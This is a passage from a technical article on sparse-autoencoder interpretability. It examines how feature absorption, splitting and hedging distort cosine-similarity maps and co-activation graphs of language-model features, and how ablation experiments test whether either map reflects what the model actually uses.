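No one has measured how much of the disagreement comes from the SAE for a whole SAE's features, but an SAE can create both disagreement and agreement between the two maps. For example, it can turn two perpendicular true features that occur together into two features that point in similar directions and never fire together. Training favours low reconstruction error and few active features, whether or not the learned features match what the language model uses. These effects change with the size of the SAE and the number of features active at once, so researchers can test for them by training SAEs that differ in these two settings.

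### How absorption reverses a relation

In a toy example, the data contain two true features, a parent P and a child C, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. C never occurs without P, just as the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE tends to learn one feature for P without C, and another for C with the direction $(P+C)/\sqrt{2}$. Ideally, it would learn one feature for each true feature.

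The sparsity penalty explains why. When both true features are present at strength 1, there are two ways to rebuild the activation vector:

$$P + C \;=\; 1\cdot P + 1\cdot C \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{P+C}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first uses two features and has a penalty of 2, while the second uses one merged feature and has a penalty of about 1.41. The merged version is also better if the SAE limits the number of active features, because it leaves room for another one.

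The encoder has to stop the parent feature from firing when C is present. It can do this with the vector $P - C$, which gives 1 on P alone and 0 on P + C. The decoder direction is still exactly P, so the feature looks like a general feature on a geometric map, and the exception for C is visible only in its activations.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure "feature absorption" and produced it in a toy model with four true features. P was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When C occurred only with P, the SAE learned the merged pair but still recovered the other two features correctly. The table compares the pairs at these rates.

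| | True features P and C | The SAE's two features |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.71 |
| Inputs on which both are active | 5% | 0% |
| Phi | 0.40 | -0.11 |

The geometric map now places this pair of features close together, even though their true directions are unrelated, and the co-activation graph no longer shows the strong link between them.

The merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with P only when P and C are equally strong. If their strengths are $p$ and $c$, the cosine is $p/\sqrt{p^2+c^2}$, which is 0.20 when C is five times as strong as P. The co-activation link disappears whatever their relative strengths.

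### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2b

The best-known case in a language model is closer to the unequal version. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2b's activations to detect the first letter of a word, without using an SAE, and then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe. At layer 3, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1.

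This feature did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for "short" and its variants fired instead. Switching that feature off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature's direction along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore supplying the information that the word starts with S.

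The absorbing feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so the two features added similar amounts of "starts with S". By these figures, the shared component contributes about 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07 to the cosine between them, too little to make them close neighbours. In this case absorption mainly damaged the co-activation graph.

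The study found absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature has by far the largest effect.

Real absorption is also less tidy than the toy version. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that almost none of the features that fire in place of a first-letter feature were its children. About half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the letter. One such feature fired on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% started with S. The paper therefore describes absorption as an overlap between two concepts, in which the SAE uses the more specific one on the tokens they share. Each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1%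 of the tokens that the general feature missed, so absorption weakens many links in the co-activation graph rather than removing one.

Cao and colleagues found false pairs when using the rule that a parent feature must fire whenever its child does. The rule also misses absorbed pairs, because the parent doesn't fire where the child does.

Counting over longer windows recovers some of these links, since a paragraph that contains "short" usually contains other words that start with S. But "Monday" and "Tuesday" also share many paragraphs and no tokens, so co-activation counts alone aren't enough to distinguish a general feature with an exception from two real alternatives.

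### How one San Francisco became eleven

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Each of the eleven covers only some of the contexts in which the city comes up, so they may rarely fire together even though their directions share a component that represents San Francisco.

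Peng and colleagues explain the closeness with an example in which the true features "pet", "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular. Every text is about either a cat or a dog, so "pet" is always present. What the SAE learns depends on how many features it has available to represent these three.

| Features available | Directions learned | "Cat" and "dog" features | General "pet" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
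| 1 | A mixture of all three | None | Fires on both |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | Cosine 0.5, never fire together | None |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | Cosine 0, never fire together | Fires on both |

With two features, the content shared by "cat" and "dog" appears on the geometric map as a cosine of 0.5. If the autoencoder learns a third feature, "pet", from the same data, that content appears instead on the co-activation graph, as links from "cat" and "dog" to "pet".

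The same thing happened to a feature for words starting with "a" in the SAEs the researchers trained for the text-embedding model gemini-embedding-2. For three of the longer prefixes, the table shows how often the best "a" feature fired on words with that prefix.

| Features in the SAE | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
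| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features for the longer prefixes fired on most of these words in place of the general "a" feature, and their directions contained part of the "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the general feature reappeared. A researcher who saw only the middle SAE could conclude that the general and specific features are largely unrelated.

A general concept can sometimes be recovered after it splits into several features. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together, the two detected the letter much better than either did alone. Neither feature has arbitrary exceptions, so someone who finds both has the general concept.

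The sparsity penalty can also work in the other direction and leave a family with only its general feature. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ specific features that are active at once, each differing from the family's shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. If every active feature costs $\lambda$, using all $k$ costs $k\lambda$. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared direction is cheaper when

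$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

They also call this outcome absorption, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones. If $k$ is 1, the shared direction never lowers the loss, because one feature fires either way and the specific one fits better. An SAE under a high penalty may therefore keep "Monday" and "Tuesday" apart but merge fruits that people usually list together.

### Many features for one circle

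Some splitting happens because a concept needs more than one dimension, not because a general concept divides into specific ones. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, the circle needs two dimensions, but each SAE feature has only one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that the usual penalty then favours many overlapping directions over two perpendicular ones.

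When a point on the circle lies between two perpendicular directions, one feature pointing directly at it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than firing both features, as in absorption. Adding features that point to other parts of the circle therefore keeps lowering the penalty.

If only one feature may fire at a time and the error must stay below 10% of the vector's length, covering the circle takes 32 directions. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.98, yet their features never fire together. A geometric map would show these features as a dense group of near-duplicates, but the co-activation graph would have no links between them.

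The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In tests on artificial circles, spheres and helices, Dalili and Mahdavi found that ordinary SAEs used tens to hundreds of near-duplicate features for one shape.

### How co-activation leaks into directions

Absorption and splitting tend to make the maps disagree, but hedging can make them agree when they shouldn't. Hedging happens when an SAE has fewer features than the data and some of the true features are correlated (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*). The SAE then mixes parts of the correlated features together, and the mixing gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption.

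In an invented example, an SAE has features for "hotel" and "passport" but none for "travel". The three true features are perpendicular and have strength 1, and "hotel" and "passport" never occur on the same token. "Travel" is present on 60% of the tokens that have either of them, and on 10% of the rest. Without a feature for "travel", the SAE can do no better than add an average amount of it. The bias supplies 0.1 on every token, and the error is lowest if the "hotel" and "passport" features each add the remaining 0.5:

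$$\text{hotel} + 0.5\,\text{travel}, \qquad \text{passport} + 0.5\,\text{travel}$$

These two directions have a cosine of 0.2, which in Gemma-2-2b's activation space is almost ten standard deviations above chance. The model's own directions for "hotel" and "passport" are perpendicular. The similarity arises entirely because both tend to occur with "travel".

The amount mixed in is the difference between the two percentages, so it would be zero if "travel" were equally common everywhere and negative if "travel" were rarer around hotels.

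### Too few active features

An SAE can have enough features and still hedge if too few of them may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using five perpendicular true features, of which two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE that averaged two active features learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active features. Training moved it away from that solution, and its versions of the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. When they made the correlations negative, these components became negative too.

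In a larger toy model with 50 true features, an average of 11 were active at a time. When the SAE was allowed only 5 active features, all of its features were mixed, but when it was allowed 18, many were still correct. At 5 active features, the mixed SAE had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Choosing the SAE with the lowest error at a given sparsity, which is common practice, would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one.

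Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so the researchers relied on indirect signs. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, varying the number of active features, and tested how well a few SAE features could perform more than 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked at around 200 active features per token, and a measure of feature mixing rose sharply as the number fell below roughly that point. The researchers estimated that the right number at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is 200 to 250, whereas most public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features per token.

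This affects the main evidence that the two maps agree. Li and colleagues found their lobes using an SAE for the same layer of the same model, with about 41 active features per token. If the estimate is roughly right, that SAE was much too sparse, and its directions probably contained traces of correlated features. Some of the match between co-occurrence groups and directions could then come from the SAE. Repeating the test with about 200 active features per token would show how much of the match remains.

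### What happened to the cosines in a larger SAE

The clearest measurement of how much cosines can change comes from Peng and colleagues in October 2026. For words starting with "a", they chose the feature that best detected each of 23 one- and two-letter prefixes, which gave 22 different directions and 231 pairs. The median cosine of the pairs fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the SAE grew from about 32,000 features to 131,000.

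The embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.018. A typical pair's cosine therefore fell from eight standard deviations above zero to less than half a standard deviation. The prefixes were no less related than before, but a geometric map of the larger SAE would hardly show their relationship.

The larger SAE also had more active features per text (128, compared with 64 in the smaller one), so either difference could have caused the fall. The number of active features may matter more, because when the researchers gave smaller SAEs 128 active features, the general letter features no longer disappeared at middle sizes. But they did not report the median cosine for that comparison. The figures also come from one family of spelling features in a text-embedding model, and cosines may behave differently in a model that generates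 text.

If the explanation is right, it also applies to the neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Alcatraz and Presidio features are close to the bridge feature because each direction contains the same San Francisco component. The features would still share content, but their high cosine similarities would partly reflect how the SAE divided that content among them. Peng and colleagues predict that such neighbours would move apart in an SAE with enough capacity, including enough active features, but no one has tested this on Claude.

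### How to check for an artefact

The easiest check is to train the same SAE again from a different random start. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this with SAEs of about 32,000 features for the small language model Pythia-160m. It counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of its match in the other SAE, and only 53% of features passed. If sharing were independent between features, both features in a pair would have counterparts about 28% of the time, so most links on a map made from one SAE could not be looked up on a map made from the other.

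Small SAEs are more stable. In a similar test that used only decoder directions, Peng and colleagues matched 92% of features at a size of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at about 32,000. Features that fire often are also more likely to reappear, so links between them are easier to check.

A link that reappears when the SAE is retrained from a new random start can still be an artefact, because both SAEs had the same sparsity penalty and absorption would reduce it as much in the second run as in the first. Changing the SAE's size and the number of active features, preferably one at a time, is therefore more informative. If two features become less similar in direction when more features are allowed to fire, their similarity probably came from mixing. If a co-activation link appears that was missing before, one feature may have been absorbing the other.

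The average absolute cosine over all pairs can help in choosing the number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it was lowest at the correct number in their toy model, and roughly where classification worked best in the language models. The absolute value is essential because positive and negative mixing would otherwise cancel out. Starting training with too many active features and then reducing the number is also safer, because SAEs that started with too few never fully recovered, even after the researchers corrected the number.

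Changing the type of SAE tests whether a relation depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Clarke and colleagues proposed this test for the number word "one", which was missing from its co-activation group. The type can make a large difference. On layer 7 of GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi measured average absorption of 0.55 for a JumpReLU SAE and 0.11 for a TopK SAE trained on the same data. Their own design, in which each unit is a small group of directions, scored 0.05. It also reconstructed slightly less of the variance than the others (98.9%, compared with 99.3% or more), so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the design.

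A general feature's failure to fire is not enough to establish absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found a correlation of only 0.15 between the absorption rate and the rate at which a letter's feature failed to fire on its tokens. The correlation rose to 0.95 when the paper counted only failures where another feature associated with the letter fired instead. Some very sparse SAEs had no feature for the letter.

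The most direct check is to label text for two concepts, find a direction for each from the model's activations without using the SAE, and compare these directions with the SAE's two features. The labels also show how often the concepts really occur together. This works only for concepts that someone can name and label, and the examples must be chosen carefully. In the toy model, C is present in a fifth of the inputs that contain P, so subtracting the average activation without P from the average with P would give $P + 0.2C$, which repeats the mixing on a smaller scale.

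The solution is to vary one concept at a time. The researcher finds P by comparing inputs that contain P but not C with inputs that contain neither, and finds C by comparing inputs that contain both with inputs that contain only P. In the toy model, this recovers P and C exactly, with a cosine of 0 between them, and the labels show that C never occurs without P.

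## Does either map show how the model uses its features?

Neither map alone shows how a model uses its features, because neither measures how the model's answer would change if a feature stopped firing. To find out, researchers change a feature's activation and run the rest of the model again. Such experiments show that groups of co-activating features can control a model's answers, but they haven't compared these groups with groups of geometric neighbours.

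### Why a link on either map isn't a cause

Inside the model, two features from the same SAE can't make each other fire. The encoder computes both from the same activation vector, and a change at one layer affects only later layers. If two features regularly fire together, as those for citations and statistical significance might, the cause is in the text or in earlier layers. Later layers may never combine them.

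Features with similar directions can also have different effects, because a feature's effect depends on which later parts of the model respond to its direction. Suppose a later component responds to how far the activation vector extends along a direction $r$. A feature with direction $d_i$ that fires at strength $f_i$ then changes the component's input by $f_i\,(d_i\cdot r)$.

In an invented two-dimensional example, two features have the directions (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, -0.32). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, high enough for many researchers to suspect duplication. But a component that reads only the second coordinate receives 0.32 from one and -0.32 from the other, so they have opposite effects on it. Two perpendicular features can have identical effects on a component. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each contribute 0.71 to a component that reads along (0.71, 0.71).

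Droste and colleagues point out a related problem for links between layers. Two features can each have a low cosine similarity with a feature in a later layer and still together make it fire, if their combined contribution moves the activation vector far enough.

### Ablation and amplification

To ablate a feature is to set its activation to zero. To amplify it is to raise its activation by some amount $s$. For the activation vector $x$, this means

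$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad x_{\text{amplified}} = x + s\,d_i$$

Ablating a feature has an effect only where the feature fires, because elsewhere there is nothing to subtract. Amplifying a feature works anywhere, but it can create activation vectors unlike any that ordinary text produces.

The formulas above leave in place the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some experiments instead replace the whole vector with the SAE's edited reconstruction. This discards the unreconstructed part, and that loss alone may change the model's answer.

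Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used ablation to show that a feature's direction can predict its effect when compared with the parts of the model that read it. They picked features whose directions should raise the scores of a group of related next tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they ablated each feature on the text that activated it most. They also ablated a control feature from the same layer that fired at the same position but did not favour a coherent group of tokens. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The cosine between two features does not include this information about what the rest of the model reads.

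### Changing the country in a question about capitals

The main test of co-activating groups comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They mostly used Gemma-2-2b, with an SAE of 16,384 features for each layer. In a typical prompt, they gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then asked for the capital of China.

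The researchers kept the five most active features on each token at each layer. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, and called each remaining connected group a component.

These links are weaker evidence than those in a graph built from a large body of text. The prompt has only about 30 tokens, and any two features that fire on "China" and nowhere else in it have a correlation of 1. Ablation then showed that usually only two or three components per prompt had a much larger effect than the rest.

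Without the China component, the model still named capitals, but the wrong ones. Its top answer changed from "Beijing", with a probability of 97%, to "Madrid", with 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". Without the capital-city component, no answer had a probability above 12%, and the leading candidates included "China" and "Shanghai".

Deng and colleagues tried to change the model's answer to a specific alternative by ablating one component and amplifying another. They used questions worded differently from the original prompts. For a question about China's main language, replacing the China component with the Nigeria one made "English" the model's top answer. For a question about China's currency, replacing both the country and relation components made the model output "Abuja", Nigeria's capital. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

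| What the researchers changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (such as China to Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (such as currency to capital) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For country facts, the larger Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, with 93%, 97% and 92%.

The verb task asked for transformations such as the past tense or a synonym. Changing the relation worked 81% of the time for "first letter" but never for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. The verb components were also less specific than the country components. Ablating verb components cut accuracy on questions they should not have affected from 100% to between 63% and 73%, whereas accuracy stayed at 93% or higher after ablating country components.

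Country components also tended to start earlier in the model than relation components. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, as did all the components for words and verbs. Most relation components appeared only in the last quarter to half of the layers. The model may therefore represent which country a question is about before it determines which fact to give.

### What the success rates leave open

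Deng and colleagues chose the components by hand, partly for their effects. For country facts, they ablated candidates and kept those whose removal changed the answer in the most sensible way. For the other tasks, they combined several components that had large effects. The success rates therefore show what well-chosen components can do, but not how often a group of co-activating features affects the model's output.

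The researchers also picked the amplification strength that worked best. Changing the country succeeded 96% of the time when they raised each feature by 10% of its highest recorded activation, but only 54% of the time when they raised it by 20%.

The comparison method used only the feature whose ablation changed the output most. On country facts, it succeeded 83% of the time for concepts and for relations, and 75% of the time for both together. A whole component worked better, but one well-chosen feature was enough in most cases.

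The experiment did not include a group chosen by decoder cosine or a random group of the same size. The group chosen by decoder cosine might have done as well. Models carry much of their activation vector forward from layer to layer, so features for China in successive layers could easily have similar directions. The experiment shows that co-activation can find useful groups, but it doesn't show that geometry would have missed them.

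### Testing single links in GPT-2 Small

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, tested links one at a time. It compared all pairs of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small, more than 6 billion pairs, over 10 million tokens, using ordinary correlation, Jaccard similarity and two one-sided scores. "Sufficiency" is how often the later-layer feature fires when the earlier-layer one does, and "necessity" is how often the earlier-layer feature fires when the later-layer one does.

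Links between layers have a possible causal direction, since earlier layers feed later ones. In one example, a feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two features in the previous layer also fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This looks like a logical AND, but co-activation counts alone don't show that the model combines the two earlier features.

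To test for causal effects, the researchers ablated the earlier feature of a pair and measured the average change in the later one. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that it could not affect the result. For each measure, they divided the range of scores into ten bands and sampled ten pairs per band for each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers.

The average effect rose with similarity on all four measures, and Balcells and colleagues concluded that their links often, but not always, match causal ones. The relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity, which Clarke and colleagues used for their co-activation graphs within a layer.

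Ablating one feature at a time can also miss a real cause. If either of two earlier features is enough to activate a later one, the later feature stays active when only one of them is ablated. Each earlier feature then appears to have no effect, although ablating both would deactivate the later feature.

Balcells and colleagues tried using the cosine between decoder directions in adjacent layers, but dropped it after unpromising early results, so their ablation tests did not include it. The two kinds of similarity still overlapped in the groups they chose to illustrate. They had formed these groups without using cosines, yet features from the same layer had cosines of at least 0.75.

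A comparison in models of single cells comes closer to checking a co-activation graph against interventions. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traced how changing one feature affected features in later layers. It reports that 91% to 95% of the affected features also appeared as targets in a separate PMI graph. But the two analyses started from entirely different source features, so they had no source-target pairs in common. The interventions also showed whether one feature raised or lowered another's activation, which a PMI score cannot show.

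### The textbook study's second graph

Winnicki and colleagues' co-occurrence graph of a biology textbook shows which concepts recur together. They built a separate "mechanism graph" to show which features in layer 20 of a Gemma model appear to support which features in layer 21 on a chosen passage.

The links pass through a transcoder, a network trained to imitate part of the model's computation using units that seldom fire. Each unit $k$ reads along a direction $r_k$ and writes along a direction $w_k$. The strength of the link from source feature $a$ to target feature $b$ is

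$$F_{ab}=\sum_t\sum_k g_a(t)\,(d_a\cdot r_k)^{+}\,u_k(t)\,(w_k\cdot e_b)^{+}\,g_b(t)$$

Here $g_a(t)$ is 1 if feature $a$ fires on token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $g_b(t)$ is defined the same way for feature $b$. The unit's activation is $u_k(t)$, the target feature's encoder vector is $e_b$, and the plus signs replace negative values with zero.

In an invented example, both features fire on a token, and the unit's activation is 4. The source direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the unit's input direction, and the unit's output direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the target's encoder vector. That token adds 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the link. If either feature is silent, the token adds nothing.

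The score therefore combines firing patterns with directions, but it does not use the cosine between $d_a$ and $d_b$. Two features with perpendicular decoder directions can have a strong link if a unit reads one and activates the other.

Including the firing patterns matters because a model's weights contain many connections that it doesn't use. An Anthropic note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that many connections implied by the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the features they link never fired together.

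Winnicki and colleagues describe the alignment scores as local linear approximations, not a complete account of the computation. The formula also drops negative values, so it misses cases where one feature suppresses another. A strong link is a plausible route from the source feature to the target feature, but confirming it would require an ablation showing that the target weakens when the source is removed.

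### A nearly perfect match that never fires

For geometry, the most detailed causal test comes from a toy model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) describes a small network that stored 22 true features well in eight dimensions. The study matched each true feature to the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine similarity to it, then ablated that SAE feature on inputs where only that true feature was present.

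The study measured causal specificity, which is how much the ablation reduced the network's output for the true feature, divided by the average change in its other outputs. A high value means the SAE feature affects its supposed target and little else.

Closer geometric matches tended to have more specific effects, with a correlation of 0.657 between cosine and the logarithm of specificity across a good SAE and a deliberately poor one. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features had no effect when ablated, because they never fired on the inputs they supposedly represented. Most of these 17 were poor geometric matches. But two of the 22 in the good SAE also had no effect, even though their cosines with the true features were above 0.9999 in magnitude.

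A second run explained such cases. The network had stored some pairs of true features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned only one feature for each pair. That feature fired for one of the two and not the other, but its direction matched both almost perfectly when the sign was ignored.

Such a feature cannot detect the second member, but it can still be used to steer. Pushing the activation vector in the negative direction raised the network's output for one of these silent matches 310 times as much as its other outputs. We therefore need to test separately whether a direction can change a model's output and whether the SAE feature detects the concept.

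The study also tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven never fired when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also suggests that geometry can identify some of the features that matter but miss more influential ones. Ablating the 16 features ranked highest by geometry shifted a language model's next-token probabilities by 0.05 nats on average. Ablating another set, which had a clear effect on the model's answers, shifted the probabilities by 0.11 nats, while ablating random features had almost no effect.

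Both studies concern how well a direction identifies an individual feature. They don't test whether two features with similar directions have similar effects, or whether the model uses them together.

### The comparison still needed

A direct comparison would rank pairs of features from one SAE by both cosine similarity and co-activation, then intervene on them. The sample should include pairs that are close on both maps, on only one, and on neither. The pairs should also be matched for how often and how strongly their features fire, since those differences could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between the maps.

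The experiment could measure two things. One is whether the features have similar effects, which requires changing each separately and comparing the resulting shifts in the model's output. The other is whether they interact:

$$I_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}-\Delta_i-\Delta_j$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the drop in the score of the model's original answer after ablating feature $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the drop after ablating both $i$ and $j$. If either feature is enough to support the answer, ablating one might not lower the score, while ablating both lowers it by 2, so $I_{ij}$ is 2. If the answer needs both features, the score might drop by 2 whether one or both are ablated, so $I_{ij}$ is -2. When $I_{ij}$ is zero, the drop from ablating both equals the sum of the two separate drops.

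*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) offers a related measure for larger sets of features. It calculates how much of the variation in a model's behaviour remains unexplained after adding up the features' individual effects, and how much of that remainder can be explained by interactions between pairs of features.

If two features are close only on the geometric map and never fire on the same token, an experimenter cannot ablate both on one token. The experimenter would have to amplify them instead, and also amplify the co-activating pairs to keep the comparison fair.
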